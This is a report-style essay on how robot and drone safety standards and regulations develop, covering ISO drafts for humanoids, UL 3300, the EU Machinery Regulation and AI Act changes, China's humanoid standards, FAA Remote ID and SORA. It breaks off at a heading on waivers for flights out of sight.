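Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, counts 160 members in the expert group, which she has chaired. Most come from industry, including robot manufacturers, integrators and companies that use robots, and others come from testing laboratories and universities. She mentions no trade unions. She works for Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms. The people who know most about robots therefore write the rules for them, as advocates of soft law promise, but workers who stand next to the machines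 have much less influence. Novanta says one benefit for companies that take part is learning early what the market and regulators will expect.

The group spent some of the eight years writing down what good manufacturers already did. For instance, the new edition requires a safety margin for lifting, although Nelson Shea knows of no case where the lack of one caused trouble. But the group also raised the number of required safety functions from a few to more than 20 and added requirements for cybersecurity. She says every robot manufacturer now has gaps to close before ISO withdraws the 2011 edition, probably in spring 2027. If she is right, ISO 10218 is changing how companies design robots, which few of the codes of conduct have done.

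The slow process also produces a document that competitors on several continents accept. Nelson Shea knows of no other machinery safety standard so widely adopted. European countries adopt ISO 10218 automatically, and the United States and Canada publish it under their own names. A maker can design one robot for all those markets, and a buyer can compare two robots that meet the same requirements. A small group could have written a good text in a year, but companies outside it would have had less reason to use the text.

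### A standard for robots that have to balance

ISO 25785-1 will be the first ISO safety standard for industrial robots with actively controlled stability, meaning robots that may fall if someone cuts their power. The proposal, which the British trade association MTA circulated for comment until 12 April 2025, stated that such robots already worked in industrial facilities and that no ISO safety standard for them existed or was in development. The standards for industrial arms did not cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excluded balancing machines, and the standard for personal care robots did not apply to industry.

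| Date | Step for ISO 25785-1 |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | British comments on the proposal close |
| June 2025 | Comments on a working draft close |
| July 2025 | Development begins, by Novanta's account, on a three-year timeline |
| January 2026 | European standards bodies start a project to adopt the text |
| By June 2026 | ISO opens consultation on a committee draft |
| September 2026 | Still unpublished, with no announced date |
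| Mid-2028 | Publication, if the three-year timeline holds |

The dates for the working draft and the committee draft, the latest stage on record, come from ISO, and the date for the European project comes from DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that ISO had published none of five texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots by September. Reaching a committee draft within a year is good progress. If one round of comments is enough, ISO could publish the standard around the end of 2027, but given the record of ISO 10218, a delay is at least as likely.

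Boston Dynamics put its four-legged robot Spot on general sale in 2020, and Agility's Digit began paid warehouse work in 2024. If ISO publishes its standard in mid-2028, it will come about eight years late for legged robots and four for humanoids. About five of the eight years for legged robots passed before anyone sent ISO's members a proposal, so faster drafting would have removed less than half of the delay. An IEEE study group of more than 60 people spent over a year on preparatory work, identifying gaps in existing standards. The Robot Report notes that the group's report was never meant to be a standard.

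The technical problem is also hard, since cutting the power is no longer a safe way to stop the robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap" and explores a safety system that supervises a humanoid in a semi-enclosed workspace using certified components outside the robot. These components can reliably detect a person and trigger a stop, but they cannot keep the robot balanced while it stops.

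The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It will not cover homes, shops or amusement parks, so it will miss most of the humanoids that makers now ship. It will also exclude robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator entirely controls. The standard might therefore not cover humanoids that a company steers remotely from an office, even though they can fall on a worker as easily as autonomous ones.

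ISO has left integration into a particular workplace to a separate Part 2. A factory that buys a compliant humanoid will still have to work out for itself what happens when the robot carries a heavy box past a staircase. The wait for Part 2 could be years, judging by the American series on industrial mobile robots. Its part on the robots appeared in 2020 and its part on integration in 2023. The last part, on the duties of companies that use the robots, followed in September 2026, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

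Two other ISO drafts are further behind. One covers industrial mobile robots that don't need to balance. According to ISO, comments on it closed in December 2025, and it was still a working draft in June 2026. The other, ISO 25874, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots, and ISO listed it as a second working draft by June. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains the usual hierarchy, in which a standard for a particular type of machine overrides a more general one where they conflict. ISO 25874 would therefore matter most for robots that fit none of the specific categories, which could well include general-purpose robots.

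The EU and China are not waiting for ISO. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, and ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* links the European version of the balancing standard to it. A Chinese government draft, described in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), sets a target date of 2028.

### Robots in shops and homes

ISO 13482 is the international standard most relevant to robots among the public. The current edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots. The revision would cover service robots in personal and commercial use, which should include a robot that guides visitors around a shopping centre. ISO registered the final draft for approval on 24 July 2025, and the draft was still at that step in June 2026. Le Fil Robotique reports that it remained unpublished in September. A final vote takes two months, so more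 than a year at this stage is unusual, and the reason for the delay is unclear.

The revision may also be less demanding than its long preparation suggests. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues that the update covers hazard identification, risk assessment and different situations of use, but does not set limits, propose tests or include enforcement suited to the complexities of people and robots working together. Enforcement is a lot to ask of a voluntary standard, but the lack of limits and tests is more serious, because a maker can judge its own robot's risks acceptable and nobody else has a number to check that judgment against.

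In North America, UL 3300 already covers many robots that deal with the public. UL, an American safety organisation that also tests products, issued a first version in August 2020 as an "outline of investigation", a document it could use for certification before a wider group had agreed on a standard (UL, 2020). In May 2021 a task group spent two days going through a list of robots to decide which belonged in the standard, according to a record made for the US consumer-product regulator (Dayal, *CPSC Staff Meeting Log*, 2021). The consensus standard appeared on 14 May 2024, almost four years after the first version (ULSE, *UL 3300*, 2024).

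UL 3300 applies to robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment, including commercial ones that work without a trained person stepping in. It excludes purely industrial robots, toys, and robots that treat or move patients (UL, 2025). This scope fits the current humanoid market much better than that of ISO 25785-1, since many humanoids perform or greet visitors.

UL 3300 also has a route to outside verification. At the end of December 2025, the US workplace-safety regulator added it to the standards that recognised laboratories can use (OSHA). The regulator had invited comments by mid-October and received none (OSHA, 2025). Perhaps nobody objected to the addition, but the lack of comments also suggests that formal opportunities to comment don't guarantee public scrutiny. A maker can still sell an uncertified robot where no law or customer requires certification,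 and most humanoids are in China, where a North American standard has little influence.

### What the standards require of learned behaviour

ISO/TS 15066, which ISO published in 2016, may be the most useful protection against a badly behaved model, although it isn't about models. It covers collaborative robots, which share a space with people without a fence, and limits force, pressure and speed when a robot touches someone. Researchers at the University of Mainz had pressed a probe against 100 adult volunteers at 29 points on the body to find how much pressure caused pain. The resulting limit for a hand trapped against a surface is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. An engineer can check that with a force gauge, whatever software moves the arm.

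ISO published this as a technical specification, a type of document for subjects that are still developing, which needs the committee's approval but not a vote of all ISO members. It came out about seven years after Universal Robots sold its first collaborative arm in late 2008. That is a long lag, but engineers had the numbers nine years before ISO put them into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. A specification for falling humanoids could similarly come out before a full standard, although someone would first have to do the measurements. Researchers could use crash-test dummies, as car engineers do, since they cannot drop a 60-kilogram robot on volunteers.

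The pain limits also need more work before they suit public places, because the volunteers were adults and less force may hurt a child's hand or head. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* shows that work on a successor covering such thresholds began in June 2025.

Beyond limiting contact, the standards ask little that is specific to learned behaviour:

- **ISO 10218:2025** requires the robot's safety functions to work reliably, but not the model that chooses its actions. ANSI lists service robots and consumer products among its exclusions.
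- **ISO 13482:2014** requires that a robot's wrong decisions do not create an unacceptable risk. This applies to a learned model as much as to any other software, but it doesn't settle how a maker should prove it.
- **UL 3300** does not mention learning in its scope.
- **ISO 25785-1** is still a draft. Novanta describes an aim of defining safe outcomes and letting makers choose how to achieve them, so that the standard can accommodate new kinds of AI control.

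Defining outcomes is sensible when the technology may change before the committee next meets, but it moves the difficulty to testing. "The robot must not fall on anyone" is clear, but a tester still has to decide how many floors, loads and shoves are enough to show that a robot complies. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the tension between flexible models and deterministic certification as a core barrier to using these models in industry. For factories, it identifies the central question as whether certified control layers can constrain the model's decisions.

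Keeping learned software outside the certified part is harder in a balancing robot, because the balance controller has to keep working during an emergency stop. Many makers now train that controller in simulation instead of programming it by hand. The committee for ISO 25785-1 may therefore have to address learned behaviour too.

### Singapore's five gaps

In July 2025, a government agency in Singapore held a workshop where more than 140 industry representatives discussed what was stopping them from using embodied AI. The results appeared eleven months later in ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), which sets out five gaps in standards:

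- **Data and privacy.** A robot's cameras record workers, customers and the building, and several companies may want the recordings. No shared rules settle who owns them, how long to keep them or who may see them after an accident.
- **Safety and reliability.** Safety checks typically end when the robot goes into service, so nobody systematically checks it again after an update.
- **Workplace safety.** Robots can strike people, but a worker who supervises several robots may also become overloaded or trust them too much. Singapore's workplace-safety council recommends marking each emergency stop to show whether it stops one machine, a zone or everything.
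- **Interoperability.** Robots from different makers often cannot coordinate with each other or with lifts and doors. In 2018 robots at Changi General Hospital blocked one another in the corridors because they had no common protocol.
- **Certification.** There is no globally recognised test of whether behaviour that a robot learned in simulation will remain safe in the real world.

ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore also say that even the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 mainly addresses pre-programmed robots and does not yet account for vision-language-action systems that keep learning after deployment. This groups together two kinds of learning that pose different problems. A robot that changes its own model while it works would be very hard to certify, but makers generally retrain a model elsewhere and send out an update, which they can test first.

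ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore want certificates limited to a particular setting, such as a hospital ward, with further checks throughout the robot's life. Like Ando, they want independent monitors outside the neural network. They warn that a system with 95% accuracy in the laboratory often drops to 60% in the field. They don't describe the tests behind those figures, which are therefore more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

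The list reflects the participants' interests. Companies that want to buy and sell robots care about lifts, procurement and access to data, and those problems slow adoption more than they injure people. The participants also wanted shared terms and expectations on data rather than rigid rules. ASTM writes standards, so it has an interest in finding gaps for them to fill. In June 2026 it launched a committee on AI in manufacturing that is supposed to develop test methods to fill the gaps. The hospital's problem suggests that this could take a while. That problem led to widely used open-source software for coordinating robots, but Singapore's standard for communication between robots, lifts and doors dates from 2025, seven years after the robots got stuck.

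### Which standards arrive early

ISO's nanotechnology committee, formed in 2005, began much as Singapore's companies would like robot standards to begin. It published definitions of nanoparticles and related objects in 2008, then developed a large vocabulary and methods for measuring particle size and other properties. It also addressed safety early, with a 2008 report on workplace practices and a 2011 report that drew on the DuPont framework for evaluating risks. These reports offered guidance but set no limit on how much of a material a worker could inhale. The US government's occupational health institute recommended nonbinding limits for fine titanium dioxide in 2011 and carbon nanotubes in 2013.

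Definitions and measurement methods let researchers compare studies, and toxicologists needed them before they could set limits. But these standards don't ensure that companies measure anything. Many of them had appeared before companies reported to France's compulsory register, yet the companies' data on the materials was still mostly unusable.

One set of definitions for automated road vehicles spread quickly. SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, published J3016 in January 2014. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a person could). At Level 2, the driver must watch the road all the time. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when asked. At Level 4, the system doesn't need a person to take over within set conditions. The US vehicle regulator published its own scale in 2013 but switched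 to SAE's in September 2016. California based its testing rules on the same levels.

J3016 spread quickly partly because complying with it takes almost no effort. A company only has to describe its system, and no car can fail. The standard's levels divide the work of driving between the human and the system but set no safety threshold, so a Level 4 car can be worse at avoiding pedestrians than a Level 2 car with an attentive driver.

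The levels still affected conduct once regulators attached duties to them, though not always for the better. Tesla told California's regulator that its "Full Self-Driving" software was Level 2, which kept it outside the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles. This classification was defensible because the driver had to supervise, but it meant that customers used the software on public roads without the permits and reports that California required of companies testing at higher levels.

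Robot standards may be following the same order. ISO began studying a working draft on humanoid training datasets on 1 April 2026 and opened consultation on the committee draft on 30 June. ISO 25785-1 took about a year to get from comments on a working draft to the same point. The dates don't show how much preparation came first, but the dataset standard covers how organisations manage and document data, and complying with it doesn't require changes to a robot's hardware. Safety thresholds take longer because setting them requires evidence about injuries and because some existing products will fail to meet them.

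China's draft plan also includes methods for grading what humanoids can do, while the Singapore white paper suggests five levels of maturity, from ad hoc testing to formal mathematical verification. Both would give buyers a simple number, as J3016 does. But a higher capability grade would mean only that a robot can do more, and a robot that can open doors and use tools has more ways to hurt someone. Singapore's levels would rank how thoroughly somebody has checked the robot, which is more useful to a shop owner who wants to know whether it is safe around children.

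## Standards given legal force

A customer can require a robot to meet a standard, but only a government can require this of every manufacturer. Governments can do so without writing the technical details themselves, and some methods leave companies more freedom than others.

| Method | What the law does | Can a company do it another way? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted means of compliance | Sets a result and lets the regulator approve documents that achieve it | Yes, if the regulator approves the alternative | US drone identification |
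| Presumption of conformity | Sets broad requirements and presumes that products built to a listed standard meet them | Yes, but the maker has to show that the product meets the requirements | EU harmonised standards |
| Compulsory standard | Bans the sale of products that don't meet the standard | No | China's compulsory national standards |

In each case the government uses expertise it lacks, and the standard gains coverage that voluntary schemes rarely achieve. But the public loses some control, because committee members write the text that inspectors and courts apply. Standards bodies also usually charge for copies. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about toy safety, that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in reading them.

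The law also comes to depend on the standard. If the committee is late, the regulator has to wait, postpone the law or apply it without the details.

### Remote ID for drones

A police officer who sees a drone over an airport cannot read its registration number from the ground. Remote ID solves this by having the drone broadcast an identifying number, its position and its pilot's position. Anyone nearby can receive the signal on a phone, but only the authorities can link the number to a name.

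In 2016 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to work with industry on consensus standards for identifying drones remotely. The standards body ASTM approved its specification, F3411, in 2019. It sets the content and format of the identification messages drones send, so one app can read those from different makers. It also covers sending them by short-range radio (Bluetooth or Wi-Fi) and over the internet.

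The FAA's proposed remote identification rule would have required most drones to transmit their identity and location both by radio broadcast and over the internet. It drew about 53,000 comments, many objecting to the cost of a data connection, poor mobile coverage in rural areas and the prospect of private companies storing flight records. The final rule dropped the internet requirement. Public comment is one of the slow steps that soft law avoids, and here it probably led to a better rule.

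The rule mostly specifies results. A drone must send its messages at least once a second, report its position to within 100 feet (about 30 metres) 95% of the time, resist tampering and test its own equipment before take-off. A maker chooses a means of compliance that the FAA has accepted, then files a declaration that its drones follow that means. ASTM had to revise F3411 and add a companion document, F3586, explaining how to use F3411 to satisfy the American rule.

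| Date | Step for Remote ID |
|---|---|
| July 2016 | Congress asks for consensus standards |
| 2019 | ASTM approves the first edition of F3411 |
| 31 December 2019 | FAA publishes its proposal |
| 15 January 2021 | FAA publishes the final rule |
| 11 August 2022 | FAA accepts ASTM's standard, with some additions |
| 16 September 2022 | Deadline for makers, which the FAA does not enforce until December |
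| 16 September 2023 | Deadline for operators |
| 16 March 2024 | FAA begins enforcing the rule against operators |

The FAA accepted the standard only five weeks before drone makers had to comply with it, so the agency gave them three more months. Operators of older drones could comply by attaching a broadcast module, but the FAA gave them another six months because modules were scarce and expensive in 2023.

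DJI's first Phantom, the drone that created the consumer market, went on sale in early 2013. ASTM published the first edition of a usable specification about seven years later, and enforcement began about four years after that. The FAA spent about one of those four years on the rule, then took 19 months to accept a standard and another 19 to begin enforcing the rule against operators. Finishing the standard sooner would have removed some of that delay, but not the time needed to equip drones that people already owned.

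The rule has much better coverage than the voluntary privacy practices of 2016, which DJI did not sign. It applies to nearly all drones that owners must register. The main exceptions are recreational drones under 250 grams and flights at approved sites. DJI had to comply, and it added the signal to many existing models through software updates.

Makers certify their own drones, but the rule requires them to arrange recurring independent audits and allow FAA inspections. Checking operators is harder, and published figures on their compliance are scarce. A Remote ID receiver detects only drones that are broadcasting, so counting violators also requires radar or another type of sensor. The US Government Accountability Office found in June 2024 that the police forces it interviewed knew little about Remote ID. The FAA was building a system to give police drone owners' details, but had no timetable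 for finishing it.

Remote ID has changed how makers build drones, but there is little evidence yet that it has changed how people fly them. Its effect on pilots matters more now that DJI has replaced its flight blocks with warnings.

### A risk assessment written by regulators

European drone rules use a different kind of document, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Its author is the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an informal group of aviation regulators from some 60 countries that has no power to make law. SORA is for flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but don't need the full certification of an airliner. Under the 2019 version, an operator works through it roughly as follows:

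1. The operator describes the flight, including the drone, the route and the people below.
2. A table gives a ground-risk class based on the drone's size and the area it will cross. A drone up to a metre across that flies out of its pilot's sight starts at class 3 over thinly populated countryside and class 5 over a town.
3. The operator can lower the class with measures such as a parachute, and separately works out the risk of meeting other aircraft.
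4. The two risks together give one of six assurance levels.
5. That level determines how strictly the operator must meet 24 safety objectives, such as crew training and maintenance, and how much proof it needs. At the lowest level of proof, the operator's own declaration is enough. At the highest, an independent party has to check it.

JARUS published this version in January 2019. The EU Aviation Safety Agency adopted it that October as an acceptable means of compliance with the EU's new drone regulation, which applied from the end of 2020. An operator may use another method but has to convince its national authority that the alternative is as good.

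SORA gained legal standing in nine months, compared with about three years for ASTM's Remote ID standard. One likely reason is that the regulators who wrote SORA were going to use it themselves. Another may be that operators must analyse their flights under SORA, whereas Remote ID required manufacturers to change their products. Revising SORA has also worked reasonably well. A 2024 version replaced vague terms such as "sparsely populated" with population densities, and the EU agency adopted it in 2025.

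SORA's approach would suit general-purpose robots because it assesses the planned use of the machine instead of assuming one fixed use. A 60-kilogram humanoid in a fenced warehouse and the same model in a toy shop would fall into different risk classes, and the shop would need stronger proof of safety. But JARUS could build its tables on decades of aviation safety data and fairly good population maps. Robot regulators have no comparable injury data and, at the end of 2026, no group equivalent to JARUS.

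### Walking robots under the EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Its health and safety requirements are binding but broad, and harmonised standards, a form of soft law, are supposed to supply the details. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique reported that no harmonised standard yet fully covered the safety of walking humanoids. The ISO standard for balancing robots, which European bodies plan to adopt, will probably arrive a year or more after the Regulation applies.

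The timetable made this likely. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Committee for Standardization* (2024) is dated 4 July 2024, just over a year after the Regulation was signed. That left two and a half years to produce standards for all kinds of machinery, when revising the industrial-robot standard alone had taken nearly eight.

A maker can still sell a walking humanoid without a harmonised standard, but it has to make its own case that the robot is safe:

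1. It carries out the usual risk assessment, including any hazards it can foresee from the way the robot is meant to learn or change after sale.
2. It follows existing standards where they fit, such as those on contact force or reliable stopping, and devises its own tests for the rest, including falls.
3. It puts the evidence in a technical file and keeps it for at least ten years. An authority with good reason can demand the source code or programming logic if it needs them to check compliance.
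4. It signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the robot's compliance, and attaches the CE mark.

An importer has to make sure that the maker has done all this, which is important when most humanoids come from China.

Some requirements are hard for a two-legged robot to meet. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and a loss of power must not lead to a hazardous situation. A humanoid whose battery fails mid-step would struggle to meet the second requirement. Under the Regulation, if the state of the art puts a requirement out of reach, the maker must come as close to it as possible. A harmonised standard would normally define how close is sufficient. Without one, the maker decides, and an inspector may disagree only after the robot is on sale.

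European Union law requires outside checks only for machines listed in an annex. Walking robots are not on the list, so in most cases a humanoid can go on sale without an outside check, even if harmonised standards don't fully cover it. Portable chainsaws for woodworking are on the list, and their makers can assess themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

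The Commission can correct this without a new law by adding a category of machine to the list. The category must present a "serious inherent potential risk" and meet one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks. Walking humanoids seem to meet both of those conditions. But the Commission must also consider accident data for at least the previous four years, and few humanoids have worked in Europe for that long. This form of adaptive regulation therefore suits machines with known accident records better than new ones. A concerned member state can at least force the Commission to make an assessment.

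The Commission can also write "common specifications" that give makers the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It may do so only if it has asked the standards bodies for a standard, they have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something unsuitable, and it expects no suitable standard within a reasonable period. This is a sensible fallback, though the Commission would need the same few experts on how humanoids fall as the standards bodies do.

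The Regulation requires a machine to identify the safety software installed on it and to keep a log of later versions for five years. An investigator could then find out which safety software an individual robot was running. But a digital change counts as a "substantial modification", which triggers a new assessment, only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. If the manufacturer had always planned to send the robots a new model, that update would probably not qualify. The manufacturer would still have to correct or recall the robots if it had reason to believe that they no longer complied.

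The Regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, including some humanoids now on sale. It also excludes household appliances covered by the EU's electrical or radio equipment laws. A maker might argue that a home humanoid is an appliance, like a robot vacuum cleaner, in which case other product-safety rules would apply.

### When a safety function learns

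A notified body must assess safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and perform a safety function. It must also assess such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine, but only the systems themselves and not the rest of the robot. The notified body may examine a sample of the design, approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or check each unit.

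A vision-language-action model that clears a table needs no outside assessment under this rule, however it was trained, because clearing a table is not a safety function. For a learned camera system that stops the arm when it spots a child, which is a safety function, the need for assessment by a notified body depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", a term the Regulation's list of definitions leaves out. It could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it could include any system that got its behaviour from machine learning.

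The narrow reading would exempt nearly every robot, because makers usually ship a fixed model. The text gives this reading some support by referring to a machine's "learning phase" and to hazards from its "intended evolution". But a fixed model can also fail to detect a child, so the safety argument favours the broad reading.

A learned balance controller that has to keep working during an emergency stop also seems to fit the Regulation's definition of a safety function. On the broad reading, many walking humanoids would need a notified body after all, to assess at least that part.

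The rule gives makers a useful incentive to keep learned software out of safety functions where they can. Makers who use a simple force limiter, separate from the model, avoid the outside assessment.

### Machinery and the amended AI Act

The AI Act originally treated machinery like most other products. If an AI system was a safety component and the product needed outside assessment, the Act's duties for high-risk AI would apply on top of the machinery rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of those duties do not apply directly. It also set 2 August 2028 as the starting date for the duties on high-risk AI in products.

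The Commission must therefore write new requirements for robots under the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the protection was moved, not dropped. That describes the law accurately, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

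Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers may rely on those under the AI Act. This may not help much soon, because late standards were among the reasons lawmakers gave for postponing the AI Act's duties, as were delays in setting up national authorities. When standards were missing, the FAA held back enforcement and the EU postponed its AI duties, but the Machinery Regulation will apply anyway. This last approach gives people near robots the most legal protection, but it depends on inspectors who can judge tests that makers devise themselves.

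The 2026 amendment also narrowed the meaning of a safety component. An AI system performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, so a model meant for automation or convenience does not. A model that steers a robot's arm might still count as a safety component, because the definition also includes components whose malfunction endangers people. But a product generally meets the AI Act's high-risk test only if product law also requires an outside assessment, which most walking humanoids seem likely to avoid.

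In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to speed up European standard-setting and give smaller companies more say in it, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposals come too late to provide a standard for humanoid robots by January 2027.

### China's recommended standards

China has moved faster. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the country's market regulator has approved six national standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general rules, perception, decision-making, motion control, task operation and simulation testing. Unitree and UBTECH helped write the perception standard.

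These are recommended standards, so companies may ignore them. In Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), E Lei explains some of the figures in them. E leads standards work at the Beijing innovation centre that headed the drafting on motion control. Nearly all the figures are performance targets, and only one is clearly a safety limit.

| Figure | Kind |
|---|---|
| Walk stably at 1 metre per second or more on flat ground, carrying nothing | Performance target |
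| Grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time with one arm | Performance target |
| Grasp soft or fragile objects successfully at least 85% of the time | Performance target |
| Move loads of 15 kilograms or more | Performance target |
| Extract and combine information with at least 95% accuracy | Performance target |
| Update information about the robot's own body at least 200 times a second | Performance target that also helps with balance |
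| Stay at or below a suggested 0.5 metres per second near people | Safety limit |

The performance targets have a reasonable purpose. Makers have been advertising figures that buyers can't compare, such as parcels sorted per hour under different conditions, and Beijing Daily reports that the standards give everyone the same tests. E describes the targets as a minimum. But a robot could meet them and still drop 15 of every 100 fragile objects, which would be more serious with hot soup than with bread rolls.

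The speed of 0.5 metres per second, which the newspaper calls a safety "red line", is only a suggestion in a recommended standard. Keeping to it would still make collisions less severe, because a moving robot's energy rises with the square of its speed. A 60-kilogram robot has 7.5 joules at 0.5 metres per second and 30 joules at 1 metre per second. But a speed limit does little about falls, the hazard that makes a two-legged robot unusual. If the same robot topples and its centre of mass drops 70 centimetres, it releases about 410 joules, however slowly it was walking.

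China will have national humanoid standards in force about three years after Agility's first paid warehouse work in 2024. ISO will have taken about four years from the same date if its balancing standard appears in mid-2028. That is a real gain in speed for China, but safety norms are only a small part of what it has produced so far.

The later plans are also mixed. The draft plan for at least 100 standards by 2028 includes safety governance and, according to Xinhua, calls for more than 200 companies to promote and apply the standards. Neither number measures what share of robots the standards would cover, since 200 small firms could ship fewer robots than AgiBot alone. The draft also proposes unique identifiers for humanoids, which might serve the same purpose as Remote ID for drones. Liu notes that China's standard system does not itself set up regular reporting on where robots are working.

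Some of the planned standards are mainly meant to help companies use robots. *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (周, 2026) describes two industry standards that the government proposed in June. One would set requirements for humanoids that inspect electrical substations, where wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points. The other would give appliance factories a way to measure how well humanoids work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which is responsible for the standards, also promotes the industry. Huanqiu's *人形机器人产业迎利好* reports that when MIIT set up a standards committee for humanoids, the concerns included incompatible interfaces and weak market trust. General safety rules were among the committee's urgent tasks, along with data collection and perception.

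### Compulsory standards for humanoids

MIIT invited comments from 3 to 9 December 2026 on nine projects for compulsory national standards (*关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). At least three concern humanoids, covering electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. Chinese law bars companies from making, selling or importing products that do not meet a compulsory standard, so these standards would bind every maker in the market.

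The notice is only about whether to begin the projects. A week is short even for that, though the finished drafts should get a longer consultation. If each took two years to write, they would appear around the end of 2028.

The ethics standard has the most public detail so far. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that robots would have to keep signalling that they are robots, ask users to confirm intimate physical contact and include a single control that turns off any emotional mode. Makers would have to encrypt biometric data, give each robot a code that nobody can alter and ensure that a scrapped robot's data is permanently destroyed. Most of these requirements are far easier to test than the Shanghai guidelines of 2024, but an inspector would need a definition of "excessive" emotional companionship before enforcing the proposed limit on it.

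The mechanical-safety standard could do more to prevent injuries, because it could set limits on falls and crushing that the recommended standards lack. It would also have unusually wide coverage, since most humanoids go to customers in China. For exports, however, Chinese law leaves technical requirements to the sales contract. A buyer in Europe would still depend on the maker's own safety case under the Machinery Regulation, unless the contract asked for a robot built to the Chinese standard.

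## Exemptions, pilot programmes and staged permission

A compulsory standard works only if somebody already knows what to require. When nobody does, a regulator can let a few companies go ahead under conditions, then revise the rules based on what happens. This is the most common form of adaptive regulation. For example, a city might let a company run ten humanoids in a shopping centre, provided that an attendant stays nearby and the company reports every fall and the hours each robot worked. After a year, the city could allow fifty without attendants if the robots hardly ever fell, or write a rule about escalators if they kept falling near them. This approach fails if the company's reports are useless, or if the city ignores them and renews the same permit every year.

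### Planned adaptation

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that had made such a loop work. Planned adaptation, as they define it, requires a commitment in advance to reconsider a rule and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

They collected 32 federal initiatives for revising rules, and only five met both conditions. They excluded more than half early, either because the initiative had not changed any substantive rule or because nobody could confirm that the agency had carried it out. Some of the remaining agencies had changed rules without studying how the old ones had worked, while others had done the studies but not changed the rules. NHTSA, the vehicle-safety regulator, had published evaluations of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that it had changed as a result.

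The five programmes covered air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. Counting all five as planned adaptation is generous, because McCray and colleagues describe the long-standing drug programme as a weak form of it, and the nutrition reviews had become irregular as funding declined.

The best example is air pollution, where Congress told EPA to review its health limits for six pollutants every five years. EPA often missed the schedule, and several reviews began only after somebody sued. But the reviews changed what EPA regulated. Its limit on airborne particles at first covered nearly all of them, then only those under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, as studies linked the smaller particles to illness. Congress also paid for ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. The same review system produced the 1997 change to the ozone limit,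 which disrupted other parts of the Clean Air Act.

None of the agencies in these cases volunteered. Officials worried that a rule is hard to enforce if it may soon change, that revising it looks weak, and that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. The successful programmes also separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided on the rule. For example, the NTSB investigates air crashes, while the FAA certifies the aircraft.

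McCray and colleagues found their cases partly by asking around, so five out of 32 is a rough figure. For robots, their most useful argument is that few people will pay for research on a question that a regulator has closed, but if a review is scheduled, they know when somebody will need the answer.

### Drone exemptions and the rule of 2016

Drones look like a good candidate for the loop, because American law barred nearly all commercial drone flights until the FAA allowed them. The agency granted its first exemptions in September 2014, to film companies, and had granted more than 5,000 within about two years. Each company had to apply separately, although many of the conditions were nearly identical.

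In June 2016 the FAA issued a general rule for drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). It let anyone who passed a knowledge test fly one for business by day, at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), as long as the drone stayed in sight and away from bystanders. The rule replaced most exemptions less than two years after the FAA granted the first ones. But the FAA had published its draft of the rule in February 2015, only five months after the first exemptions, so it can't have learned much from them by then.

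The rule also let the FAA waive particular limits, and most of the early waivers were for flying at night. The FAA then changed the rule. GAO's *Drones* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that since April 2021 a pilot with up-to-date testing or training may fly at night if the drone carries an anti-collision light visible for three miles. These conditions resemble those in the waivers, and the FAA had received no reports of accidents under the waivers when it proposed the change.

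### Waivers for flights out of sight

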